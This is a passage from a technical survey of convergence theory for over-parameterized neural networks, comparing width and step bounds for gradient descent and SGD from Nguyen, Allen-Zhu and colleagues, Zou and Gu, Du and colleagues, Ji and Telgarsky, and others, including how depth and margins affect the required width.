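which is more than statement 3 requires.

Starting points that satisfy the conditions are easy to construct. Nguyen sets the output weights to zero, picks hidden weights for which $\alpha>0$, and multiplies them all by a large number $\beta$. This makes $\alpha^2$ grow like $\beta^{2L}$, faster than the right-hand sides of the conditions. The features are then so large that small changes to the output weights are enough to fit the labels. An ordinary random start needs a wider last layer to meet the same conditions.

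Nguyen's theorem applies when every layer is trained, but all the progress its proof guarantees comes from the output weights. The proof only limits how much the hidden layers can disrupt that progress, and it would work just as well if they contributed nothing. Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) warned in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization* that training all layers together can degenerate into fitting the last layer alone, which is a convex problem. They therefore fixed the output weights at their random values, so that any progress had to come from the hidden layers.

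### Two inputs and infinitely many neurons

With one hidden layer, random weights $w\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$ and features divided by $\sqrt m$, each entry of $HH^\top$ is an average over neurons. As $m$ grows, it approaches $G_{ij}=\mathbb E[\sigma(w^\top x_i)\,\sigma(w^\top x_j)]$. For two inputs of length 1 at an angle $\gamma$,

$$G_{11}=G_{22}=\frac12,\qquad G_{12}=\frac{\sin\gamma+(\pi-\gamma)\cos\gamma}{2\pi}.$$

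The eigenvalues are $\frac12+G_{12}$, for the sum of the two residuals, and $\frac12-G_{12}$, for their difference. If the inputs are orthogonal, $G_{12}=1/(2\pi)\approx0.159$, so the smaller eigenvalue is about 0.34. If the inputs' correlation $\cos\gamma$ is 0.9, the smaller eigenvalue is only about 0.045.

| Correlation | Distance between inputs | $\lambda_{\min}$, output weights | Time to shrink the difference 100-fold | $\lambda_{\min}$, hidden weights |
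|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.41 | 0.341 | 13.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.045 | 102 | 0.115 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 0.0048 | 950 | 0.027 |

The times are for gradient flow on the output weights alone. Two close inputs produce almost equal features, so a change in the output weights moves both predictions by almost the same amount. Training can therefore adjust their sum quickly, but changing their difference takes large changes in the weights. When the inputs are a small distance $\phi$ apart, the smaller eigenvalue is about $\phi^2/4$, so halving the distance cuts the guaranteed rate to about a quarter.

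This guarantee is for the worst-case labels. With correlation 0.9 and network outputs that start at zero, labels of $+1$ and $-1$ put the whole error in the slow direction. If both labels are $+1$, the whole error is in the fast direction, whose eigenvalue is 0.955, and it shrinks 100-fold in a time of about 5.

The last column of the table is for training the hidden weights instead, with output weights fixed at $\pm1$. The corresponding matrix has off-diagonal entry $\cos\gamma\,(\pi-\gamma)/(2\pi)$, and its smaller eigenvalue is about $\phi/(2\pi)$ for close inputs, which is much larger than $\phi^2/4$. The jump in ReLU's derivative helps because a fraction $\gamma/\pi$ of the neurons are active on exactly one of the two inputs, and changing their weights moves one prediction without the other.

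With more than two examples, the smallest eigenvalue of the full matrix is at most that of the submatrix for any pair. Adding inputs from the same bounded region brings the closest pair together, so $\lambda_{\min}$ must fall. For this reason, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* notes that assuming a positive smallest eigenvalue can be too restrictive, and it bounds the true risk without this assumption.

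### Why few neurons switch

Three earlier proofs, all first posted in November 2018, assume that every hidden layer is wide. They rely on the fact that training a very wide network can change its predictions completely while barely changing any individual neuron's weights.

A rough calculation for one hidden layer shows why. Let the output be $\frac1{\sqrt m}\sum_jv_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x)$ with $v_j=\pm1$ and $w_j\sim\mathcal N(0,I)$. If each $w_j$ moves by about $1/\sqrt m$ in a useful direction, each neuron changes the output by about $1/m$, and the $m$ changes add up to order 1. A neuron can switch on or off for a given unit-norm input $x$ only if $w_j^\top x$ started within about $1/\sqrt m$ of zero. Roughly $0.8/\sqrt m$ of the neurons start that close, which is about 80 neurons when $m=10{,}000$.

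Since almost all neurons stay as they were, the gradients hardly change, and the network is nearly linear in its weights:

$$f_\theta(x)\approx f_{\theta_0}(x)+\langle\nabla f_{\theta_0}(x),\,\theta-\theta_0\rangle.$$

In the kernel regime, also called lazy training, the tangent kernel stays close to its initial value, and the residuals shrink as they would in linear regression.

In *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks*, Du, Lee and colleagues (2019) made this argument rigorous for full-batch gradient descent on networks with smooth activations. They show that with enough width, the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the last hidden layer's incoming weights starts and stays near a fixed matrix that depends only on the inputs and the architecture. If $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of that matrix, each step with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies the loss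 by at most $1-\eta\lambda/2$. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler had introduced the tangent kernel in 2018 and shown a similar stability, but Du and colleagues point out that this earlier result covers infinitely wide networks trained for a finite time and does not establish convergence to a global minimum.

The proof of Du and colleagues does not cover ReLU, because it needs the activation's derivative to change gradually. Allen-Zhu and colleagues instead count the neurons that switch. Suppose each hidden weight matrix has moved by at most $\omega$ in spectral norm, and leave aside powers of $L$ and logarithms. The inputs to the $m$ neurons of a layer start out as Gaussians of typical size $1/\sqrt m$, and the movement changes them by a vector of length about $\omega$. Choose a threshold $\xi$:

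- About $\xi m^{3/2}$ neurons have an initial input smaller than $\xi$, and all of these might switch.
- Any other neuron needs a change of at least $\xi$ to switch. At most $\omega^2/\xi^2$ neurons can have one, because the squares of the changes add up to at most $\omega^2$.

The two counts are equal when $\xi=\omega^{2/3}/\sqrt m$, and their total is then of order $\omega^{2/3}m$. So the fraction of neurons that switch is at most about $\omega^{2/3}$. With $\omega$ of order $1/\sqrt m$, this is $m^{-1/3}$, which is worse than the earlier estimate of $m^{-1/2}$ because it allows for weight changes concentrated on the most sensitive neurons. The bound holds for all weights within distance $\omega$ at once, so it covers the weights that training reaches even though they depend on the random start.

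The count is the basis for two properties of the loss near the start. One is a lower bound on the gradient,

$$\|\nabla\Phi(\theta)\|^2\ \ge\ c\,\frac{\phi\,m}{n^2}\,\Phi(\theta),$$

where $c$ is a constant and $\phi$ is the smallest distance between two training inputs. The danger is that the gradients of different examples cancel. To exclude this, Allen-Zhu and colleagues take the example with the largest residual, and look for neurons that are close to switching on this example but not on any other. Because distinct inputs stay distinct as they pass through the layers, at least a fraction of order $\phi/n$ of the neurons qualify. A small random part of such a neuron's initial weights decides whether it is active on the chosen example, and leaves its activity on the others unchanged. The contribution of the chosen example is therefore present or absent with equal probability, while the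 rest of the sum is fixed, and the two cannot cancel in both cases. Allen-Zhu and colleagues call a loss with this property "almost convex", though the inequality excludes bad critical points without implying convexity.

The other property limits how much a finite step can overshoot. For a smooth function, the loss after a step $\Delta$ differs from its linear prediction by at most a multiple of $\|\Delta\|^2$. ReLU's kinks add another term:

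$$\Phi(\theta+\Delta)\le\Phi(\theta)+\langle\nabla\Phi(\theta),\Delta\rangle+C_1\,\omega^{1/3}\sqrt{nm\log m}\,\sqrt{\Phi(\theta)}\,\|\Delta\|+C_2\,nm\|\Delta\|^2,$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ grow polynomially with $L$. Allen-Zhu and colleagues call this semi-smoothness. The extra term is proportional to $\|\Delta\|$, so smaller steps do not make it negligible compared with the gain. Only a smaller $\omega$ does, because fewer neurons then switch.

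With $\Delta=-\eta\nabla\Phi$, the gain is at least of order $\eta\phi m\Phi/n^2$, and the kinks reduce it by an amount of order $\eta\,\omega^{1/3}nm\Phi$. Gradient descent therefore makes progress as long as $\omega$ is well below $(\phi/n^3)^3$. As in Nguyen's proof, the training loss decays geometrically, which limits the total distance the weights travel, here to about $n^3/(\phi\sqrt m)$. This distance is smaller than the permitted $\omega$ when $m$ is well above $n^{24}/\phi^8$, so the weights then never leave the region where the argument works. This is why $n$ appears to the 24th power in the width condition.

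Allen-Zhu and colleagues also show that, at one output, the trained network differs from its linear (kernel-regime) approximation by at most about $L^3\omega^{4/3}\sqrt m$. When $\omega$ is of order $1/\sqrt m$, this bound shrinks only like $m^{-1/6}$. For smooth activations, *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) improves on a dependence of this type and shows that gradient descent and SGD on a finite deep network approximate gradient descent with the fixed kernel of the infinitely wide network.

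In practice, a network's weights often move further from their initial values than the theorems allow. Allen-Zhu and colleagues plotted the loss around the path of SGD for a 19-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 images, and found that the gradient was still large enough to lower the loss. The proofs do not explain this encouraging result.

### Classification

Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018) used the same kind of argument in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* for two classes with labels $\pm1$, and found the same power $2/3$ in the number of switching neurons. They only need inputs with different labels to be at least $\phi$ apart. Inputs with the same label can be arbitrarily close, since their gradients push the network in similar directions and don't cancel.

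With cross-entropy loss, the decay is no longer geometric. When the loss on an example is small, its gradient is proportional to that loss, so the squared gradient is proportional to the square of the loss rather than to the loss itself. Under gradient flow, this makes the loss fall like $1/s$. Accordingly, in *Gradient descent optimizes over-parameterized deep ReLU networks* (2019), by Zou, Cao and colleagues, reaching a loss of $\varepsilon$ takes a number of steps proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, and a width that also grows like $1/\varepsilon$. The growing width fits with the earlier observation that the weights must grow without bound as this loss tends to zero, since they would eventually leave any fixed region around the start. Classifying every training example correctly is easier, because it only requires the average loss to fall below $\log(2)/n$, which happens after finitely many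 steps in a network of fixed width.

### Minibatches

The theorems of Nguyen and of Du and colleagues apply to full-batch gradient descent. With minibatches, a step that lowers the loss on the chosen examples can raise it on the rest. The total training loss may therefore rise, so an induction that relies on it shrinking at every step fails.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues fix the argument by tracking $\log\Phi$. On average, a minibatch step lowers it by at least order $\eta\phi m/n^2$. A single step can raise it by at most order $\eta Lmn^{3/2}/\sqrt B$ for batches of $B$ examples. Over $t$ steps, the average decrease grows in proportion to $t$, while the random fluctuations grow only like $\sqrt t$, by a concentration inequality for martingales. The total decrease eventually exceeds the fluctuations, but the steps must be small enough to keep the loss from rising far before then.

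For this reason, their step size for SGD is about $B/n$ times the step size for gradient descent, up to logarithmic factors, and the number of steps is about $n/B$ times as large. Each step needs gradients for only $B$ examples instead of $n$, so the two bounds on total computation are the same up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the distance travelled is larger for SGD by a factor of $\sqrt{n/B}$.

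The decay stays geometric because, as with constant targets, every residual is zero at the solution, so the minibatch noise vanishes there. Usually, SGD with a constant step size stalls at a level set by that noise. The decay is also geometric for a strongly convex sum of functions that all have their minimum at the same point.

For classification, Zou and colleagues must also assume that the slope of the loss function is bounded above, as well as below, by the same power of the loss, in order to control the path of SGD. Their bounds on the width and the number of steps sufficient for zero training error are each larger for SGD than for gradient descent, by a factor between $n^2$ and $n^4$.

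## How wide must the network be?

For squared loss on $n$ training examples, theorems require widths from about $\sqrt n$ to $n^{24}$ neurons per layer, while a power of $\log n$ is enough for some classification problems. Zou and Gu require $n^8L^{12}/\phi^4$ neurons in every hidden layer for full-batch gradient descent on deep ReLU networks with squared loss, standard Gaussian initialization and any distinct unit-norm inputs. With $n=1{,}000$, $L=3$ hidden layers and $\phi=1$, that is about $5\times10^{29}$ neurons per layer, ignoring constants.

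Other theorems require far fewer neurons, but under different assumptions. Nguyen's theorem requires only one wide layer. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2022) reduces the width to about $\sqrt n$ neurons per layer, but only for smooth activations. For classification with one hidden layer, *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019) proves that a width polylogarithmic in $n$ (at most a power of $\log n$) is enough if the data have a margin. *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2019) extends this result to deep networks, and *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) weakens the dependence on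 depth.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors, including the $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ in the number of steps for squared loss. Here $\varepsilon$ is the target loss, $B$ is the batch size, $m'$ is the width of the other hidden layers and $\gamma$ is the margin. In Du and colleagues' result, $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting kernel matrix. In Nguyen's, $\alpha$ is the smallest singular value of the last layer's features at the start of training.

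| Source | Activation | Method | Loss | Layers that must be wide | Width | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018 | ReLU | GD | squared | all hidden | $n^{24}L^{12}/\phi^8$ | $n^6L^2/\phi^2$ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2018 | ReLU | SGD | squared | all hidden | $n^{24}L^{12}B/\phi^8$ | $n^7/(B\phi^2)$ |
| Du and colleagues, 2019 | smooth | GD | squared | all hidden | $2^{O(L)}n^4/\lambda^4$ | $2^{O(L)}n^2/\lambda^2$ |
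| Zou and Gu, 2019 | ReLU | GD | squared | all hidden | $n^8L^{12}/\phi^4$ | $n^2L^2/\phi$ |
| Zou and Gu, 2019 | ReLU | SGD | squared | all hidden | $n^{17}L^{12}/(B^4\phi^8)$ | $n^5/(B\phi^2)$ |
| Zou and Gu, 2019, $L=1$ | ReLU | SGD | squared | the hidden layer | $n^{11}/(B\phi^5)$ | $n^5/(B\phi^2)$ |
| Nguyen, 2021, special start | ReLU | GD | squared | last hidden | $n$ | $1/(\eta\alpha^2)$ |
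| Nguyen, 2021, random start, $L=1$ | ReLU | GD | squared | the hidden layer | $n^2$ | $1/(\eta\alpha^2)$ |
| Nguyen, 2021, random start, deep | ReLU | GD | squared | last hidden | $n^3\max(m',d)^3$ | $1/(\eta\alpha^2)$ |
| Bombari and colleagues, 2022, special start | smooth | GD | squared | last two hidden | $\sqrt n$ | $nd/m$ |
| Ji and Telgarsky, 2019, $L=1$ | ReLU | GD, SGD | logistic | the hidden layer | $1/\gamma^8$ | $1/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ |
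| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | ReLU | GD, SGD | logistic | all hidden | $L^{22}/\gamma^8$ | $L^2/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019, no margin | ReLU | GD | logistic | all hidden | $n^{12}L^{22}/\phi^4$ | $n^3L^2/(\phi\varepsilon)$ |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | ReLU | GD | logistic | all hidden | $L^{16}/\gamma^8$ | $L/(\gamma^2\varepsilon)$ |

### Where the powers of n come from

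In the proofs of Allen-Zhu and colleagues and of Zou and Gu, training moves each weight matrix by at most some $D/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the network's width. The argument works while each matrix stays within a radius $\omega$ of its initial value, which is guaranteed if $m\ge(D/\omega)^2$.

| Bound | $D$ | $\omega$ | $(D/\omega)^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues, GD | $n^3/\phi$ | $\phi^3/n^9$ | $n^{24}/\phi^8$ |
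| Zou and Gu, GD | $n/\sqrt\phi$ | $\phi^{3/2}/n^3$ | $n^8/\phi^4$ |
| Zou and Gu, SGD | $n^{5/2}/(\phi\sqrt B)$ | $\phi^3B^{3/2}/n^6$ | $n^{17}/(B^4\phi^8)$ |

The radius also shrinks like $L^{-6}$, which accounts for the factor $L^{12}$ in every width.

Zou and Gu improved both lengths. They bound the gradient from below using neurons close to switching on any of the $n$ examples, not just on the one with the largest residual, which raises the bound by a factor of $n$. The larger gradient outweighs the error from neurons switching over a wider region, so $\omega$ grows. They also relate the length of each step to the decrease in loss. A step of size $\eta$ moves the weights by $\eta\|\nabla\widehat R\|$ and lowers the loss by about $\eta\|\nabla\widehat R\|^2$. Together with the lower bound on the gradient, this limits the distance moved in each step to at most about $n/\sqrt{\phi m}$ times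 the drop in $\sqrt{\widehat R}$. These drops add up to at most the initial $\sqrt{\widehat R}$, however many steps training takes.

For $n=1{,}000$ examples, $L=3$ and $\phi=1$, the improvement reduces the width the proof requires from $5\times10^{77}$ neurons per layer to $5\times10^{29}$. The smaller network still has about $6\times10^{59}$ weights, and with $\phi=0.1$ each layer would have to be 10,000 times wider. Allen-Zhu and colleagues concede that their polynomials are large, and attribute most of the factors to a worst-case treatment of ReLU's kinks.

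The required width also depends on whether the bound must cover worst-case data. For one hidden layer, Zou and Gu quote an earlier condition by Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, $m\ge n\|X\|^6/\lambda^4$, where $\|X\|$ is the largest singular value of the input matrix and $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the infinitely wide network's tangent kernel. In the worst case, $\|X\|^2=n$ and $\lambda$ is only about $\phi/n^2$, so the condition becomes $n^{12}/\phi^4$, which is worse than Zou and Gu's $n^8/\phi^4$. But for random inputs with $d\le n$, $\|X\|^2$ is about $n/d$. If $\lambda$ is also of constant order, the condition is $n^4/d^3$, or a million neurons for $n=1{,}000$ and $d=100$. Zou and Gu's bound is stated in terms of $\phi$, so it does not reflect the smaller $\|X\|$ and larger $\lambda$ of such data.

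### Why SGD needs more width in these proofs

With minibatches, both lengths get worse. The loss may rise from one step to the next, so its decreases no longer bound the distance travelled. Zou and Gu instead bound the length of each step and add up the bounds. A minibatch of $B$ examples can have an average loss $n/B$ times that of the whole training set, so the bound on a step's length can be $\sqrt{n/B}$ times what it would be using the whole training set's average loss.

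The radius shrinks because switching neurons add an error proportional to $\omega^{1/3}\sqrt{\widehat R}\,\|\Delta\|$ for a step $\Delta$. In full-batch gradient descent, $\Delta$ is proportional to the full gradient, so this error gets smaller if the gradients of different examples partly cancel. A minibatch gradient can stay large when the full gradient is small, because the minibatch may leave out the examples whose gradients would cancel its own. The expected progress still depends on the full gradient. For this progress to exceed the error in SGD, $\omega^{1/3}$ must be below about $\phi\sqrt B/n^2$, compared with $\sqrt\phi/n$ for full-batch gradient descent.

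Three of the nine extra powers of $n$ in the SGD bound come from the longer path and six from the smaller radius. In the running example, the bound requires $5\times10^{56}$ neurons per layer with $B=1$ and $5\times10^{48}$ with $B=100$. The bound on the number of steps rises from 9 million for gradient descent to $10^{15}$ for SGD with $B=1$. Counted in gradients of single examples, the SGD bound is still about 100,000 times the gradient descent bound, although practitioners use SGD because it takes less computation.

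Noise explains at most part of this gap, because the SGD bound is still $n^{13}L^{12}/\phi^8$ when $B=n$ and each minibatch contains every example once, which makes SGD identical to gradient descent. For one hidden layer, Zou and Gu reduce $n^{17}$ to $n^{11}$ by tracking each neuron's movement separately, which makes the error from neurons that switch on or off proportional to $\omega^{2/3}$ instead of $\omega^{1/3}$.

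Progress in 2026 on SGD with squared loss concerned the true risk. Xu and Zhu had analysed SGD with fresh examples at a width exponential in $L$. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* needs only polynomial width, and it covers SGD that repeatedly draws single examples from a fixed training set. It does not prove that the training loss tends to zero, so it does not improve on $n^{17}$. Its width requirement also involves large powers, because one error term after $T$ steps is of order $(\eta T)^4dL/m^{1/3}$, which is small only if $m$ is well above $(\eta T)^{12}(dL)^3$.

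### One wide layer

Nguyen's smallest width, $n$, applies to specially constructed initial weights. For random initial weights, he uses LeCun's initialisation, in which each weight's variance is one over the number of inputs to its neuron. A width of order $n^2$ is then enough for a network with one hidden layer, if the inputs resemble random vectors of high enough dimension.

With more layers, widening the last one no longer helps under this scheme. Let $w$ be its width. The proof requires $\alpha^2$ to exceed a quantity that contains the squared norm of the last hidden weight matrix, and both grow in proportion to $w$. Nguyen therefore draws the output weights with variance $w^{-4/3}$ instead of $w^{-1}$. Their squared norm is then about $w^{-1/3}$, and the condition becomes

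$$w\ \gtrsim\ w^{2/3}\,n\max(m',d),\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad w\ \gtrsim\ n^3\max(m',d)^3 .$$

The paper describes this width as cubic in $n$, which is accurate only if the input dimension $d$ and the widths of the other layers grow very slowly with $n$. If $d$ grows in proportion to $n$, the required width is $n^6$. For $n=1{,}000$ and $d=m'=100$, it is $10^{15}$ neurons, though only one layer must be this wide. The result treats $L$ as a constant and assumes that the inputs come from a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian.

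Nguyen's method cannot work with fewer than $n$ neurons in the last hidden layer, because the features of $n$ examples are then linearly dependent. Bombari and colleagues avoid this limit by using the weights between the last two hidden layers. Layers of widths $w_1$ and $w_2$ have $w_1w_2$ weights between them, so the part of the tangent kernel that comes from these weights can have full rank when each layer has only about $\sqrt n$ neurons. They prove that its smallest eigenvalue is at least of order $w_1w_2$ at a standard random initialization.

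A modified initialization keeps the eigenvalue large during training. Each neuron in the last hidden layer has a copy with the opposite output weight, so the network initially outputs zero. The variance of the output weights is $d^3n^2$ times the usual constant, which makes the outputs so sensitive to the hidden weights that tiny changes to those weights are enough to fit the labels.

Like the proof of Du and colleagues, this one does not cover ReLU, but Bombari and colleagues consider that restriction technical. In their experiment, four-layer ReLU networks trained with Adam, a variant of SGD, fitted random labels once the width was of order $\sqrt n$. The theorem also requires that no layer be much wider than the one before it, so the input dimension must be at least of order $\sqrt n$. The exact condition is that $w_1w_2$ grows faster than $n\log^8n$, and the logarithms are not negligible.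 For $n=1{,}000$, $\sqrt n$ is about 32, but $\sqrt{n\log^8n}$ is about 72,000.

### Classification with a margin

With squared loss, the network has to match $n$ numbers. A classifier only needs an output of the right sign on each example, and a single direction of movement in weight space may achieve this for all examples at once. Ji and Telgarsky assume that such a direction exists for an infinitely wide network with one hidden layer. Formally, there is a function $u$ with $\|u(z)\|\le1$ for all $z$, such that for every example

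$$y_i\,\mathbb E_{z\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\big[\langle u(z),x_i\rangle\,\mathbf 1\{z^\top x_i>0\}\big]\ \ge\ \gamma>0 .$$

Here $z$ is a neuron's initial weight vector, and $u(z)$ is the direction to move it, up to the sign of its output weight. Since each example activates only half of the neurons on average, the margin $\gamma$ is at most $\tfrac12$. If a hyperplane through the origin separates the two classes with margin $\gamma_0$, $u(z)$ can be the same for every neuron, and $\gamma=\gamma_0/2$.

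Moving the weights a total distance $\rho$ in this direction improves the output on every example by about $\rho\gamma$. The logistic loss decays exponentially with the output, so a loss of $\varepsilon$ requires only $\rho\approx\log(1/\varepsilon)/\gamma$, plus a term of order $\sqrt{\log n}/\gamma$ to offset the random initial outputs. Let $\overline W$ be the hidden weights at the end of this movement, and $W_t$ those at step $t$. For steps of size $\eta\le1$,

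$$\eta\widehat R(W_t)\ \le\ \|W_t-\overline W\|^2-\|W_{t+1}-\overline W\|^2+2\eta\widehat R^{(t)}(\overline W),$$

where $\widehat R^{(t)}$ is the loss of the linear model built from the gradients at step $t$. As long as that model has a loss of at most $\varepsilon/4$ at $\overline W$, summing over steps gives an average training loss of at most $\varepsilon$ after $2\rho^2/(\eta\varepsilon)$ steps.

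The width has to keep the linear model accurate. Each neuron moves by at most about $\rho/(\gamma\sqrt m)$, so at most about this fraction of the neurons can switch on a given example. A neuron that switches started with an input of at most that size, and its output weight is $\pm1/\sqrt m$. Together, the $m$ neurons therefore disturb the linear model by at most

$$m\cdot\frac{\rho}{\gamma\sqrt m}\cdot\frac1{\sqrt m}\cdot\frac{\rho}{\gamma\sqrt m}=\frac{\rho^2}{\gamma^2\sqrt m}.$$

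This must be small compared with the gain $\rho\gamma$, which requires $m$ to be well above $\rho^2/\gamma^6$, or $1/\gamma^8$ up to logarithms.

Ji and Telgarsky give explicit constants. For $n=1{,}000$ examples, a target loss of 0.01 and a success probability of 0.7, their theorem requires a width of $7.4\times10^6/\gamma^8$, where $\gamma$ is the margin. Increasing $n$ to a million raises this width by only 26%, whereas the $n^8$ bound grows by a factor of $10^{24}$. Halving the margin multiplies the width by 256. Even at the largest possible margin, the theorem requires about two billion neurons, and at $\gamma=0.1$ it requires about $7\times10^{14}$.

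The gap between SGD and gradient descent nearly disappears in this setting. The proof compares the weights with $\overline W$ at each step using only the current example, so the total loss does not have to fall at every step. Ji and Telgarsky's SGD theorem assumes fresh examples from a distribution, which can be the uniform distribution on a fixed training set. With a target error below $1/n$, the theorem then implies that SGD classifies every training example correctly at some point within about $n/\gamma^2$ steps.

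Their proof uses the fact that, with one hidden layer and fixed output weights, doubling the hidden weights doubles the output. This is not true of deep networks, so Chen and colleagues instead bound how far the network deviates from its linear approximation near the initial weights. Earlier proofs needed this deviation to be below the target loss, but they show that a constant such as $\tfrac18$ is small enough. The deviation is at most about $L^{11/3}\gamma^{-4/3}m^{-1/6}$, so a width of about $L^{22}/\gamma^8$ is sufficient. Their theorem also holds when a small fraction of examples violate the margin condition.

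Li and colleagues reduce the power of $L$ in the deviation from $11/3$ to $8/3$, partly by bounding the deviation more tightly and partly by showing that the weights move less. Because the deviation shrinks like $m^{-1/6}$, removing one power of $L$ from it removes six from the required width, a factor of 729 for $L=3$. Their theorem covers full-batch gradient descent, and they leave the SGD case open. Their bound on the true risk requires a further factor of $n^3d$ in the width.

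### Margins that shrink with n

A width of $1/\gamma^8$ is polylogarithmic in $n$ only if the margin $\gamma$ does not shrink much as the data set grows. Ji and Telgarsky show that for random labels, the margin is at most $1/\sqrt{20n}$ with probability 0.9, whatever the inputs. The width is then at least $(20n)^4$, or $1.6\times10^{17}$ for a thousand examples.

For arbitrary labels, they guarantee only $\gamma\ge\phi/(100n^3)$, provided that no input is within $\phi$ of another input or its negative. Substituting this into $1/\gamma^8$ gives $n^{24}/\phi^8$, the same powers as in the 2018 bound of Allen-Zhu and colleagues. Chen and colleagues directly prove a better bound, $n^{12}L^{22}/\phi^4$, which requires separation only between inputs with different labels. They also remove the factor $1/\varepsilon$ from the earlier width bound of Zou, Cao and colleagues. But for $n=1{,}000$, $L=3$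 and $\phi=1$, their bound is $3\times10^{46}$ neurons per layer, more than Zou and Gu need for squared loss. So these theorems allow narrower networks for classification only if the labels have a simple enough relation to the inputs.

The relation need not be linear. In the noisy 2-XOR data that Ji and Telgarsky analyse, one of the first two coordinates is zero and the other is positive or negative. The label depends only on which of the two is zero, and the remaining $d-2$ coordinates are random signs. No linear classifier separates the classes, but the margin $\gamma$ is at least $1/(60d)$. Since there are $2^d$ possible inputs, $n$ can be exponentially large in $d$, and $1/\gamma$ is then at most of order $\log n$.

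### Lower bounds

In general, a network needs about $n$ parameters to fit arbitrary real labels on $n$ examples, and hence about $\sqrt n$ neurons per layer. For smooth activations, Bombari and colleagues match this up to logarithmic factors. Classification can need fewer parameters, since its labels impose inequalities on the network's outputs instead of equations.

The margin-based proofs also require a minimum width, because they need the initial gradients to separate the classes. Ji and Telgarsky take four noisy 2-XOR examples that differ only in the first two coordinates. If $d\ge20$ and the width $m\le\sqrt{d-2}/4$, then with probability one half no linear classifier separates the initial gradients. In terms of the guaranteed margin $\gamma$, the width must therefore be at least of order $1/\sqrt\gamma$, while the sufficient width is $1/\gamma^8$. For $d=402$, the lower bound rules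 out widths of five or less, and the sufficient width exceeds $10^{35}$.

A narrower network might still learn the data if its weights move far from their initial values, where these proofs do not apply. The upper bound is also very loose in practice. For $d=6$ the guaranteed margin $\gamma$ is $1/360$, so $1/\gamma^8$ is about $3\times10^{20}$. Li and colleagues trained networks with only 128 neurons on such data, and the test error fell roughly in proportion to $1/n$.

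## What happens to the wide-network guarantees as depth grows?

The guarantees for wide ReLU networks hold at any depth, but only if the width grows much faster than the depth. Zou and Gu's theorems require a width proportional to $L^{12}$, where $L$ is the number of hidden layers, so doubling the depth multiplies the required width by 4,096. If width and depth grow at the same rate, the tangent kernel stays random however large the network becomes, and the infinite-width argument no longer applies.

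### Where depth enters the proofs

A proof about a deep network has to bound products of layer matrices. For a given input, let $D_\ell$ be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron in layer $\ell$ and a 0 for each inactive one. The layer multiplies its input by $D_\ell W_\ell$. Under He initialisation, this matrix stretches some vectors by a factor of more than 2, so multiplying the norms of 20 layers gives a bound of more than a million. But Allen-Zhu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the norm of the product is at most of order $\sqrt L$.

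The two bounds differ so much because the vectors that one layer stretches most are unlikely to be those that the next layer stretches most. A stack of wide random layers almost preserves the length of any fixed vector, and the factor $\sqrt L$ comes from bounding the stretch of all vectors at once. Du and Hu (2019) derive the same bound for layers without ReLU in *Width Provably Matters in Optimization for Deep Linear Neural Networks*. They split the $m$ coordinates into about $L$ blocks. The length of a fixed vector changes by more than 10% with probability at most $e^{-cm/L}$, which is small enough to control every direction within one block simultaneously. A general vector is a sum of about $L$ pieces, one per block, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality their lengths add up to at most about $\sqrt L$ times the length of the vector.

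Training adds another difficulty because moving the weights switches some neurons on or off, which changes the input to the next layer and makes more neurons switch there. The number of switches is easy to bound given the change in the features, and vice versa, but alternating between the two bounds multiplies the error by a constant at each layer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues avoid this with a double induction. If each weight matrix moves by at most $\omega$ in spectral norm, at most about $\omega^{2/3}Lm$ neurons switch in any layer, and the features change by at most about $\omega L^{5/2}$. The relative change in the tangent kernel is then at most about $\omega^{1/3}L^3$. To keep this last bound constant when the depth doubles, the weights can move only $1/512$ as far.

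The proof also requires distinct inputs to stay separated in every layer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that two inputs at distance $\phi$ remain at a distance of order $\phi$ throughout the network, whereas a cruder argument would lose a factor exponential in $L$. They assume that $\phi$ is at most of order $1/L$. For data further apart, $1/L$ has to replace $\phi$, which changes their width bound from $n^{24}L^{12}/\phi^8$ to $n^{24}L^{20}$.

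### Polynomial bounds for ReLU, exponential bounds for smooth activations

Du and colleagues' theorem for plain networks with smooth activations requires a width of $2^{O(L)}$ and step sizes that are exponentially small in the depth $L$. Their proof bounds the difference between the finite-width kernel and its infinite-width limit. An error $\mathcal E$ in the first layer may grow by a constant factor in each later layer, so the bound at the last layer is $2^{O(L)}\mathcal E$. The width must therefore be exponentially large in $L$ to make $\mathcal E$ small enough. With suitably scaled skip connections, the factor per layer is $1+O(1/L)$, and the product of $L$ such factors stays bounded.

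Du and colleagues attribute the exponential bound to their analysis, so it does not show that smooth activations are harder to train. They add that careful initialisation may avoid it for activations such as ReLU. A 1% error in the size of ReLU's input causes exactly a 1% error in the size of its output. Another activation could enlarge the error, and a proof for a whole class of activations has to allow for that. Smoothness also makes an exponential bound easy to obtain, because composing $L$ functions of bounded slope and curvature gives a function whose slope and curvature are at most exponential in $L$. This shortcut does not work for ReLU, so Allen-Zhu and colleagues had to do a more careful analysis. They also dispute the claim by Du and colleagues that skip connections bring an exponential improvement, since for ReLU the bounds are polynomial with or without them.

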